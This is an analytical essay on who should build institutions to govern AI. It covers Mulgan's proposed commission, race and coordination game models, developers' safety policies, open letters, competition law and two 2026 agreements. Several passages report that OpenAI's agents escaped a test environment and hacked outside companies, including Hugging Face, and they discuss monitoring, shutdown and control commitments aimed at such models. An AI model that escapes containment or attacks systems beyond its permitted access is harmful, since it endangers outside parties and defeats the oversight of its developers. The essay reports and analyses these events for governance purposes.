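# Who is responsible for building institutions to govern AI when private efforts are uncoordinated

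## The case for a public institution for AI, and its terms

AI governance means deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence, and making sure those decisions are followed. Governments do part of this through law. Companies, charities and professional groups do much of the rest, mostly separately, by publishing safety policies, testing systems and signing public appeals. Geoff Mulgan, who ran the British innovation foundation Nesta from 2011 to 2019, argued early on that these separate efforts cannot govern AI without a public body behind them.

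Mulgan's *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* began as a talk he gave in February 2016 to the Alan Turing Institute, a data science research centre in London. He proposed a new public institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of machine intelligence, by which he meant algorithms, machine learning tools and uses of big data. The phrase now also has to cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Mulgan called institutions of this kind a precondition for "informed public trust", which he thought essential to reaping the technology's full public and economic benefits. He saw human fertilisation as one example of how to earn trust, and GM crops and personal health data as examples of how a lack of trust impedes progress.

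He put the point about private firms most sharply a few months later, in a speech at the launch of the British government's ethical framework for data science, published as Nesta's *Political arithmetic*. He said private organisations should try to embed ethics in their work, but the rules would ultimately have to involve "accountable public power", and it was "neither fair nor realistic" to expect firms to solve problems that are public by nature. He was predicting that firms would fail at the job, but his objection about fairness would hold even if some firms did it well, because it concerns whose job it is.

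In an overview for Nesta, Mulgan gave the commission the task of guiding "behaviours, understanding, norms and rules", with "some formal powers of investigation and action". In a Cambridge lecture in June 2017, which the university's Centre for Science and Policy summarised in *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017*, he wanted it to connect foresight about the technology, risk reduction and public engagement. The commission's effect would depend heavily on how much "action" its formal powers allow. If it can inspect a company but cannot order it to change anything, the public learns more but the company need not behave any differently.

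Mulgan objected to private efforts that have no public authority around them, but he did not want the public body to replace everything that companies do. *Anticipatory regulation* (Mulgan, 2017) described how regulators since the 1970s had tried to set constant, simple rules and then stand back. He thought this still worked fairly well for stable industries, but badly where small firms can become big very fast and large ones operate across several sectors at once. He wanted regulators in such fields to revise their rules continually, use guidelines where they can, and promote self-regulation. He placed the Machine Intelligence Commission among the new bodies that might handle questions cutting across sectors.

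### Terms

An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that assigns roles, makes decisions and outlives the people who set it up. The driving test is an everyday example, since it continues after examiners retire and a pass in one town counts in the next. Mulgan (2024), in *Designing New Institutions*, used the word a little more narrowly, for organisations with a public purpose and some formal standing. He acknowledged that no clear boundary separates institutions from other organisations. He wanted the formality because enthusiasm and informal arrangements can work "fantastically well for short periods" but rarely carry people through setbacks and crises.

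A private initiative is a governance effort that companies, charities or professional groups start and run without legal authority, such as a charity's scheme to award a fair-trade label to coffee growers. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep, such as a supermarket's announcement that it will stop selling eggs from caged hens by a certain year. Self-regulation goes further, because an industry makes rules for its members and enforces them. A football league, for example, can fine its clubs but has no power over a team that never joined.

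Clout is the power to make companies comply. A food inspector who can close a dirty kitchen has it, and a restaurant critic does not. Credibility is how much good reason outsiders have to believe that a promise will be kept or a finding is honest. Someone buying a used car has little reason to trust what the seller says about the engine, and more reason to trust a mechanic they hired themselves. A body may need both clout and credibility, and having one does not bring the other. The mechanic cannot force the seller to repair anything, and an inspector who takes bribes can still close kitchens even though nobody believes the certificates.

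The argument for a commission is about governing AI, which means setting rules for those who build and sell the technology. Using AI in government is a separate matter. One of Nesta's own pilot projects, for example, helped a council use machine learning to predict housing violations. Mulgan's overview for Nesta lists the two under separate headings, but his speech on data ethics did not separate them. The public may not either, since a botched public-sector algorithm can make people distrust AI that no government built.

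Private initiatives in 2026 take several forms. Developers publish safety policies that set out the tests they will run on a model and the steps they will take if the results are worrying. Industry forums bring rival developers together to share research and agree on good practice. Evaluators outside the companies test models and compare their methods through networks. Researchers, employees and public figures sign open letters calling on companies or governments to act.

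### The argument in six premises

The list below is a reconstruction of the case from Mulgan's talks and papers. The words clout and credibility are not quotations from him.

1. Governing AI needs things that no company can supply alone.
2. Private initiatives lack clout, so they cannot bind a company that prefers not to comply.
3. Private initiatives lack credibility, so outsiders have too little reason to believe what companies promise or report.
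4. The failures that result lower public trust in the whole field, and not only in the company at fault.
5. Lost trust costs economic benefits, because people and organisations resist or avoid useful technology.
6. So a body with public authority must be built, and someone has the duty to build it.

The sixth is a conclusion with a further claim about duty attached. Two separate arguments support it. One is an economic argument about trust. The other is that some problems are public by nature, and it would still hold if distrust turned out to cost the economy very little. Mulgan used both but relied more on the economic one, which is also easier to check against evidence.

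Companies may be unable to supply some kinds of governance alone, and cars are a useful example. In *Designing new public institutions for the UK in the 2020s and beyond*, Mulgan observed that most countries now govern cars through a "lattice of institutions", with bodies that license vehicles, manage roads, test drivers, regulate emissions and so on. He expected a comparable pattern for AI. No carmaker's goodwill could replace these institutions, because a driving test that one manufacturer ran for its own customers would protect nobody from the other drivers on the road. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further in a talk summarised in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. He called for the world to manage advanced AI as a global public good rather than leave it solely to market forces or geopolitical rivalry. His claim is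 about what ought to happen, and it needs support from something like the car example to explain why markets would fall short.

The early internet shows that it can also matter whether the state or private firms come first. *Nobody's Blueprint* (Kim, 2026) recounts that for roughly two decades after 1969, an American defence research agency set the agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols and universities built the technical foundations. Private firms took part within a framework the state had designed. A public framework for AI would have to fit around companies that already dominate the technology.

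In *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness*, a study of how prepared British government was around 2018, Andrews found an imbalance of information, resources and power between governments and the large technology companies. He argued that this let the companies set the terms of the debate. He cited Google's announcement of its own ethical framework for AI and a senior Facebook executive's role in shaping British AI policy, though he noted that the executive was working for a different company when first publishing his advice to the government.

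Andrews also listed cases in which companies had apparently built algorithms to deceive lawmakers and regulators, including Volkswagen's evasion of emissions controls and Uber's resistance to the enforcement of local traffic laws. These cases only partly support the case for a public institution. If firms would deceive agencies with legal powers, an industry forum without such powers could do little to deter them. But the agencies' powers did not prevent the deception, and a new commission with similar powers would have the same trouble unless it could examine the software better than they could. That is perhaps the best reason to take "inspect" as seriously as "influence" in Mulgan's proposal.

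Mulgan has grown blunter about credibility over the years. In September 2026, he and Juha Leppänen, his co-founder at the Institutional Architecture Lab, wrote in Philea's *The trouble with our institutions* that "Business will always put its interests first." That alone does not show that companies will break their promises, since keeping them may be in a company's interest, for instance where customers would otherwise leave. The harder problem is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promises, so an honest company looks much like a dishonest one.

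The economic premises began as forecasts. Mulgan told his 2016 audience that if governments ignored data ethics, "periodic public backlashes" were more or less guaranteed and would make it much harder to reap the benefits of new tools. In the Cambridge lecture, according to CSaP's summary, the danger was that crises and scandals would become a major barrier to progress. Others still make the claim. In *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, Margetts and Mökander (2025) presented a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, and warned that a lack of trust would undermine the government's plans for growth. None of these statements is a measurement. Mulgan himself described citizens as "highly pragmatic" and willing to share even very sensitive data when they can see a benefit. Such people might keep using a technology even if they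 distrust its makers.

An Edelman poll that Mulgan himself recently cited, with Leppänen, complicates the argument. People in 25 countries rated public institutions as both less competent and less ethical than business or charities, so it is not obvious why putting a public body in charge of AI would raise their trust in it. Mulgan's best answer comes from his history of British institutions, many of which governments abolished within a few years. He suggested tentatively that the survivors tended to have some mix of moral purpose, perceived competence and strong relationships with the public or with experts. If so, public authority gives an institution a chance to earn trust but does not confer any at the outset. The 2016 proposal calls such an institution a precondition for trust, so creating one would not guarantee that trust follows.

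Existing regulators already have public authority, so a reader could accept all of this and still not want a new body. Andrews reported that a House of Lords committee ruled out general AI-specific regulation in 2018 and preferred to rely on the regulators of each sector. He noted that Britain's financial and data protection regulators had real experience with algorithms. Mulgan replied in 2024 that many of the issues, such as facial recognition and legal liability, cut across sectors, and that existing institutions were unlikely to be enough, given the history of past technologies. In his judgement, the centre for data ethics that the British government set up in 2018 "never won political engagement". Stix (2021) likewise held that governing AI would require new national and international institutions.

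The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raises a different objection in *Want AI you can trust?*, published in July 2026. The paper shares much of Mulgan's diagnosis: principles have multiplied, nobody is clearly responsible for making trust in AI work in practice, and governance risks becoming a set of "disconnected initiatives". But it proposes connecting existing organisations in a federated network with no central authority, through common standards for reporting incidents and shared methods of evaluation. That would help organisations that want to cooperate but would do much less about a company that does not, so the choice between the network and the commission depends heavily on whether the premise about clout is true.

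The claim about duty is the least developed part of the case. In 2016 Mulgan was addressing the British government, which he said had "no choice but to be part of the conversation". Ten years later he and Leppänen turned to foundations and civil society, and asked who would lead if they did not. They wrote that political parties are ill-suited to the work, businesses look after their own interests, and most public intellectuals prefer critique to design. Mulgan and Leppänen have some stake in the answer, since their own lab designs institutions with governments and foundations, and Philea, which published the piece, is an association of European foundations. Their argument also works by elimination, which gives grounds for thinking the other candidates are poorly placed but doesn't establish that foundations and civil society have an obligation to lead. Designing an institution is also a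 smaller task than giving it legal power, which only governments can do.

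## Why separate private efforts do not add up

If a company spends a year working out how to test a model for a dangerous ability and then publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free, and even people who have never bought anything from these companies are a little safer. Economists call such a method a public good because it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. The company bears the whole cost of the work but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to do less of it than the companies would jointly want.

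That shortfall is one kind of coordination failure, an outcome that leaves everyone worse off than they could have been if they had acted together. Other kinds have different causes and need different remedies, so the choice between the Atlantic Council's network of willing organisations and Mulgan's commission depends partly on the kind of failure.

### Three games for two companies

In each game below, companies X and Y choose at the same time. Each cell lists X's payoff first and Y's second. The numbers are illustrative.

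Both companies want a common format for incident reports, so that each can learn from accidents with the other's models. But X has already built its software around format A, and Y around format B.

| | Y uses format A | Y uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **X uses format A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **X uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each would rather accept the other's format than receive reports it cannot read. Once they settle on one, neither gains by leaving it, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. They only need a convenor to bring them together and pick a format, by coin toss if necessary.

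Testing before release is harder, because it takes time that a rival might use to get ahead. In the next game, each company still wants to test thoroughly, as long as the other does.

| | Y tests thoroughly | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X tests thoroughly** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **X rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. X does best by doing what Y does, since testing gives X 4 rather than 3 if Y tests, and rushing gives X 2 rather than 1 if Y rushes. If X thinks Y will test with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, for testing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for rushing. Testing has the higher expected payoff when p is above one half.

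Two companies that both want to test thoroughly may rush just because each doubts that the other will test. An inspector they both trust can prevent this by reliably reporting that each is testing, without any power to punish. But the doubt grows with the number of rivals. If thorough testing is worthwhile only when every rival does it, and each of seven rivals is independently 90% likely to, the chance that all seven will is about 48%, which is too low to justify testing.

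Now change the payoffs so that a company does best of all by rushing while its rival tests. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Y tests thoroughly | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X tests thoroughly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **X rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Rushing pays X one point more than testing whatever Y does, and the same goes for Y, so both rush and get 2 when they could have had 3. Better information doesn't help, because a company that knows for certain that its rival will test has every reason to rush. What helps is a penalty. Take 2 points from any company that rushes:

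| | Y tests thoroughly | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X tests thoroughly** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **X rushes** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

With the penalty, X scores 3 by testing and 2 by rushing if Y tests, and 1 by testing and 0 by rushing if Y rushes. So both companies test, neither is penalized, and each ends up one point better off than before. A company might therefore sincerely ask a government to regulate it, provided the rules also bind its rivals.

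Repeated interaction can sometimes deter rushing as a penalty would. If Y responds to X rushing once by rushing in every later round, X gains a point now and loses a point in each of those rounds. X will then keep testing as long as it values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. But this requires that Y can see what X did and that X believes there will be later rounds that matter.

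The kind of institution companies need therefore depends on which game they are in. A convenor needs almost no power, and an inspector needs credibility. A body that imposes penalties needs both power and credible information, or it will punish the wrong company. Someone who can't tell whether companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to prefer the penalty, because in an assurance game the same 2-point penalty would also make testing the better choice for each company, whatever the others do. The drawback is that the institution may be more powerful than necessary.

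### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much safety teams would give up in a race between more than two competitors to build the first powerful AI. Each of the n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

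The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and if μ is at least en, the teams take every precaution. With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway, so it expects to lose less by reducing its safety.

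Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With e at 1 and μ at 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

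Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. But in the model, extra teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Less intuitively, knowing how they compare can lead teams to take more risks. A team that learns it is weak has little hope of winning unless it takes risks. When everyone can see the ranking, the leader cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up stops trying to catch up, and it cuts them more when the runner-up is closer. When e is 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1.

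These percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the model has one finish line and no customers, courts or second chances. The direction of the results is more useful. The result about knowledge concerns what teams know about each other's capability, whereas in the assurance game, knowledge of each other's precautions restored cooperation. A public body could therefore improve matters by reporting which teams test properly, but could make them worse by reporting which teams are ahead. Public benchmark rankings already reveal much about which teams are ahead.

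In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) took the danger of such a race seriously but didn't think it was inevitable. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from getting to market early, don't compete to make the least safe medicine. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive in established industries. AI developers faced weaker versions of the same pressures.

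They also say that cooperation is rational for a company when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Here p is the probability that the other company cooperates, and the company's payoff is a when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. Raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d, therefore favours cooperation. For instance, joint research can raise a, and the penalty of 2 lowered both c and d.

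All three worked at OpenAI, one of the competing companies, and they were fairly hopeful, with conditions, that the industry could do some of this itself. Their analysis assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admitted might not be true. They expected repeated dealings to make cooperation easier, but thought that very rapid progress might leave companies with something closer to a single dealing. They also acknowledged that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement, and much of the later argument over independent evaluation is about this problem.

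### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdrew a safety guarantee that it had made unilaterally. Semafor reported that under the old policy, the company would stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company hadn't felt it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

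This case seems to support the theory only in part. Anthropic wrote in the same passage that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and it found the political climate hostile to regulation. The claim in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice" therefore goes further than the company's own account.

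The guarantee had some effect while it lasted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version of Anthropic's policy in 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have followed. Anthropic also found that it could manage the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025. The next levels were harder to meet, because stopping the most capable state hackers, for example, would probably take help from national security agencies. Going first seems to have worked while the burden was small. GovAI worried that rivals would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

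Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it plans to take regardless of what others do, and a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry. It has committed to following the more demanding list where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A company in an assurance game would make this kind of offer, but the offer has little effect until someone can give the company grounds for that confidence.

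In July, 1,386 employees of rival companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

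Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because any lab that slowed alone would risk defeat. But a lab that slows alone also does badly in an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a company would still rush if it knew that all the others were holding back, and the letter doesn't settle that. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such agreement doesn't settle it either, because players in a prisoner's dilemma can all agree that everyone should test, and then all rush. Even one company with those payoffs may be enough to make the others rush in what would otherwise be an assurance game, since the best reply to a rival that is bound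 to rush is to rush as well.

Amodei's proposals roughly separate what a company can do alone, such as sharing information about itself, from limits that would also have to bind its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) unilaterally commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. It leaves common limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and beyond that to coordination between governments.

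In November, Amodei (2026) also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a single company can influence others by example. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reported that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In Askell and colleagues' terms, recruits who care about safety raise the payoff for cooperating. The evidence is Amodei's recollection, and this approach can only work for practices that recruits or customers notice. He evidently didn't think it was enough, since he proposed legislation in the same essay.

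Meanwhile the companies paused separately, and neither pause obliged anyone else to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced it to pause training. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay.

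Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may well be right, because six weeks can use up a large part of one company's lead while postponing dangerous capabilities by only a few days. It is hard to ask a company to make that sacrifice alone.

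The estimate does not isolate the effect of coordination. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so six weeks without pretraining at every company would probably have caused little delay too. Lifland was more hopeful about another experiment, in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If the wait applied throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, he expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's model too, so its result is not an independent check.

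The mathematician Häggström (2026) thought the 14 days were far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compared them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in fog. An institution that could make every company comply would still need to choose an adequate limit.

### Four letters

Advocates outside the companies have also worked separately. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared *Pacing the Frontier* with three letters that appeared in September and October. Two were about independent evaluation and had 141 and more than 200 signatures. The third, on human rights, had 84 signatories, mostly from outside the rich Western countries. Pielemeier found that the organisers had worked at about the same time but independently, that relatively few people had signed more than one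 letter, and that the field suffered from "a critical lack of stakeholder coordination".

Pielemeier runs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the human rights letter. That project aims partly to bring such groups together. His point about signatories is also weaker than it looks. Only employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so it could not be expected to share many names with a letter from academics and civil society groups.

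All four sets of signatories want independent oversight, and three of the four letters point to a need for shared standards. As with the incident-report format, people want compatible things but nobody has brought them together. A convenor might help them a lot with little effort. But no meeting of letter-writers could grant the employees' request for a way to slow all frontier AI development.

### The case for many separate efforts

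The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave perhaps the best-known reasons for doubting that people in a prisoner's dilemma need a central authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that overuse could have ruined, and found many whose users had made and enforced their own rules. In the Turkish port of Alanya, fishers drew lots each year for the fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took almost no effort, because the fisher whose turn it was at a good spot was there to defend it.

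Ostrom called governance polycentric when it has many decision-making centres that are partly independent but take account of each other. Such a system can try several rules at once and copy those that work. If one body makes a bad rule or falls under the industry's influence, the others can carry on.

AI offers some support for this. Anthropic's framework began as one company's experiment. Anthropic says its principles helped inform early AI policy, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar frameworks. But the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected, and it was able to revise its own policy within two and a half years. If a commission had written the same thresholds into binding rules in 2023, it would have imposed the mistake on everyone and might have been slower to correct it.

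But Ostrom's fishers had advantages that AI companies lack. They could see who was fishing where, and they bore much of the damage if the stock collapsed. Developers can't easily see each other's training runs, and much of the harm from a failure may fall on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Ostrom also found that long-lived arrangements usually had monitors and graduated penalties, that governments at least tolerated their rules, and that larger systems nested local bodies inside wider ones. Four letters whose organisers did not coordinate are not a polycentric system in her sense. Her work gives a good reason to keep private experiments running alongside a public body, as Mulgan also wanted, but a much weaker reason to have no public body.

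### What the law lets rivals agree

Competition law is an obstacle to companies that try to escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreement, because it exists partly to keep them in one. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies involved, and that their customers benefit from it. American and European law therefore prohibit agreements between rivals that restrict competition, and an agreement to limit output can be as unlawful as one to fix prices. If the leading developers promised each other to hold back new models for three months, a court might well treat that as an agreement to limit output.

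Companies can legally do a good deal short of a private pact. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay does not raise the legal problems a pact would. Rivals can usually share safety research, and American courts generally weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition. American law also protects rivals who petition the government together, so a joint appeal for government action, like *Pacing the Frontier*, is legally much safer than a pact.

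An agreement between competitors can be unlawful even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The case for an agreed pause in AI closely resembles that argument. European law explicitly exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm, but the companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits and that the restriction is indispensable.

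It is unclear how a court would treat a pause for safety, and that may be enough to deter companies. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. American companies also have less official guidance than they did when Askell and colleagues pointed them to the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The competition authorities withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and did not replace them at the time.

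The law's suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A pause could protect the leading company as well as the public, and a judge would have trouble telling which purpose an agreement between the companies served.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body, The Information reported in *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Such a body could agree on report formats and testing methods with fairly little legal risk, but the risk would grow if it limited what members may train or release. Thomas pointed out that the body that regulates American stockbrokers can hold more than 3,000 competing firms to common standards without breaching competition law because Congress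 wrote the arrangement into law.

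## Whether private bodies can bind companies that would rather not comply

Mulgan's case depends on the claim that private initiatives lack clout. A voluntary scheme may work well for companies that already want to cooperate, so the test of its clout is what it can do about a company that doesn't. Such a company can avoid complying in several ways, and a scheme needs a separate power to block each one.

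| Part of clout | What the arrangement can do | What a reluctant company does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Include every company whose conduct matters | Stays outside |
| Access to information | Find out what a company is doing, even if it objects | Hides what it does |
| Power to set rules | Adopt rules that some members oppose | Holds out for weaker rules |
| Power to punish | Make breaking a rule cost more than keeping it | Breaks the rule and carries on |
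| Staying power | Hold a member that wants to leave | Leaves |

These parts depend on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gained 1 point by rushing, and a 2-point penalty deterred it. But if the company expects an inspector to catch it with probability d, the expected penalty is 2d, which exceeds the gain only when d is above one half. A body with harsh penalties may deter nobody if it rarely catches violations. A fine also won't deter a member that can leave without losing anything. American stockbrokers can't easily leave their industry's regulator, FINRA, because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it.

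Private bodies can have influence or expertise without the power to compel a company. Other developers copied Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, but it gave nobody the power to stop Anthropic from withdrawing its central guarantee. An outside evaluator may know more than any government about testing a model and still be unable to delay its release.

Three arrangements from 2026 show what voluntary governance can do under favorable conditions, because governments backed all three. An industry forum acting alone would have less leverage over companies.

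### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Donald Trump. The Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the companies promised controls to monitor each model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. They also promised to give the staff who oversee models enough authority to stop the models from hacking other systems, and to have a committee of independent board members review internal reports on how the controls were working.

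The audits are the only layer that brings in outsiders. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is a useful check on a model that goes out of control, but it makes the company's intentions the standard, so a model could pass even if its designers intended something reckless. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord also needs rules for auditors, partly because careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly.

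The other layers produce information mainly for the company itself, which may not be enough. On the day of the signing, Duball recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models, raised months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An empowered board committee might have acted on those concerns, though its members would still have been directors of the company that wanted to move quickly.

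Duball found that nobody had announced any way to enforce the commitments. Nothing in the announced terms would keep a signatory from leaving. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he didn't name any members or describe its powers.

Supporters can reply that it is too early to judge. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono considered it a positive step in many ways. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that binding enforcement or federal oversight would have to back it up, although the think tank's July paper had proposed a network with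 no central authority.

Publishing a promise can also make it partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company advertised independent audits that never took place, the FTC might have a case. It would have more trouble proving that a company had broken a promise of "robust internal controls". Duball noticed that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

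### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris on 9 November. Its full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three main commitments:

1. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format.
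2. Everyone involved accepts responsibility according to their role. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation.
3. The signatories will share information, report incidents and develop early warning systems.

The second commitment goes further than anything reported from the White House accord, because it lets an outside authority set the rules. But if a country has no standards for frontier models, a commitment to comply with them requires nothing of a company. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the United States, which did not sign and where Congress has yet to pass any of the frontier AI bills before it.

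The developers have more discretion under their own promises. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently keeps evaluators out could read this as permission to continue. The developers also agreed to build ways to shut down model operations, including during training and internal use, which is valuable because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. But this promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

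The declaration contains no penalties and no procedure for signatories that break their word. On incidents, the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they did not create one. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, about four months after the hack. If it happened again, the declaration would give Hugging Face good reason to complain, but it sets up no body with the power to settle the complaint.

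### Who signed and who did not

| | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Signed | Did not sign |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia | Did not sign | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| United States | President signed | Did not sign |
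| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Thirteen companies signed the White House accord or the Paris Declaration, and only two of them signed both. The White House accord covers more of the strongest American developers. The Paris Declaration is more demanding, but Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it, and neither did the two countries that host most of the leading developers. The governments that signed can still regulate foreign companies that sell in their markets. A company that sells in France, for example, must obey French and European law wherever it is based. But governments would have that power without the declaration.

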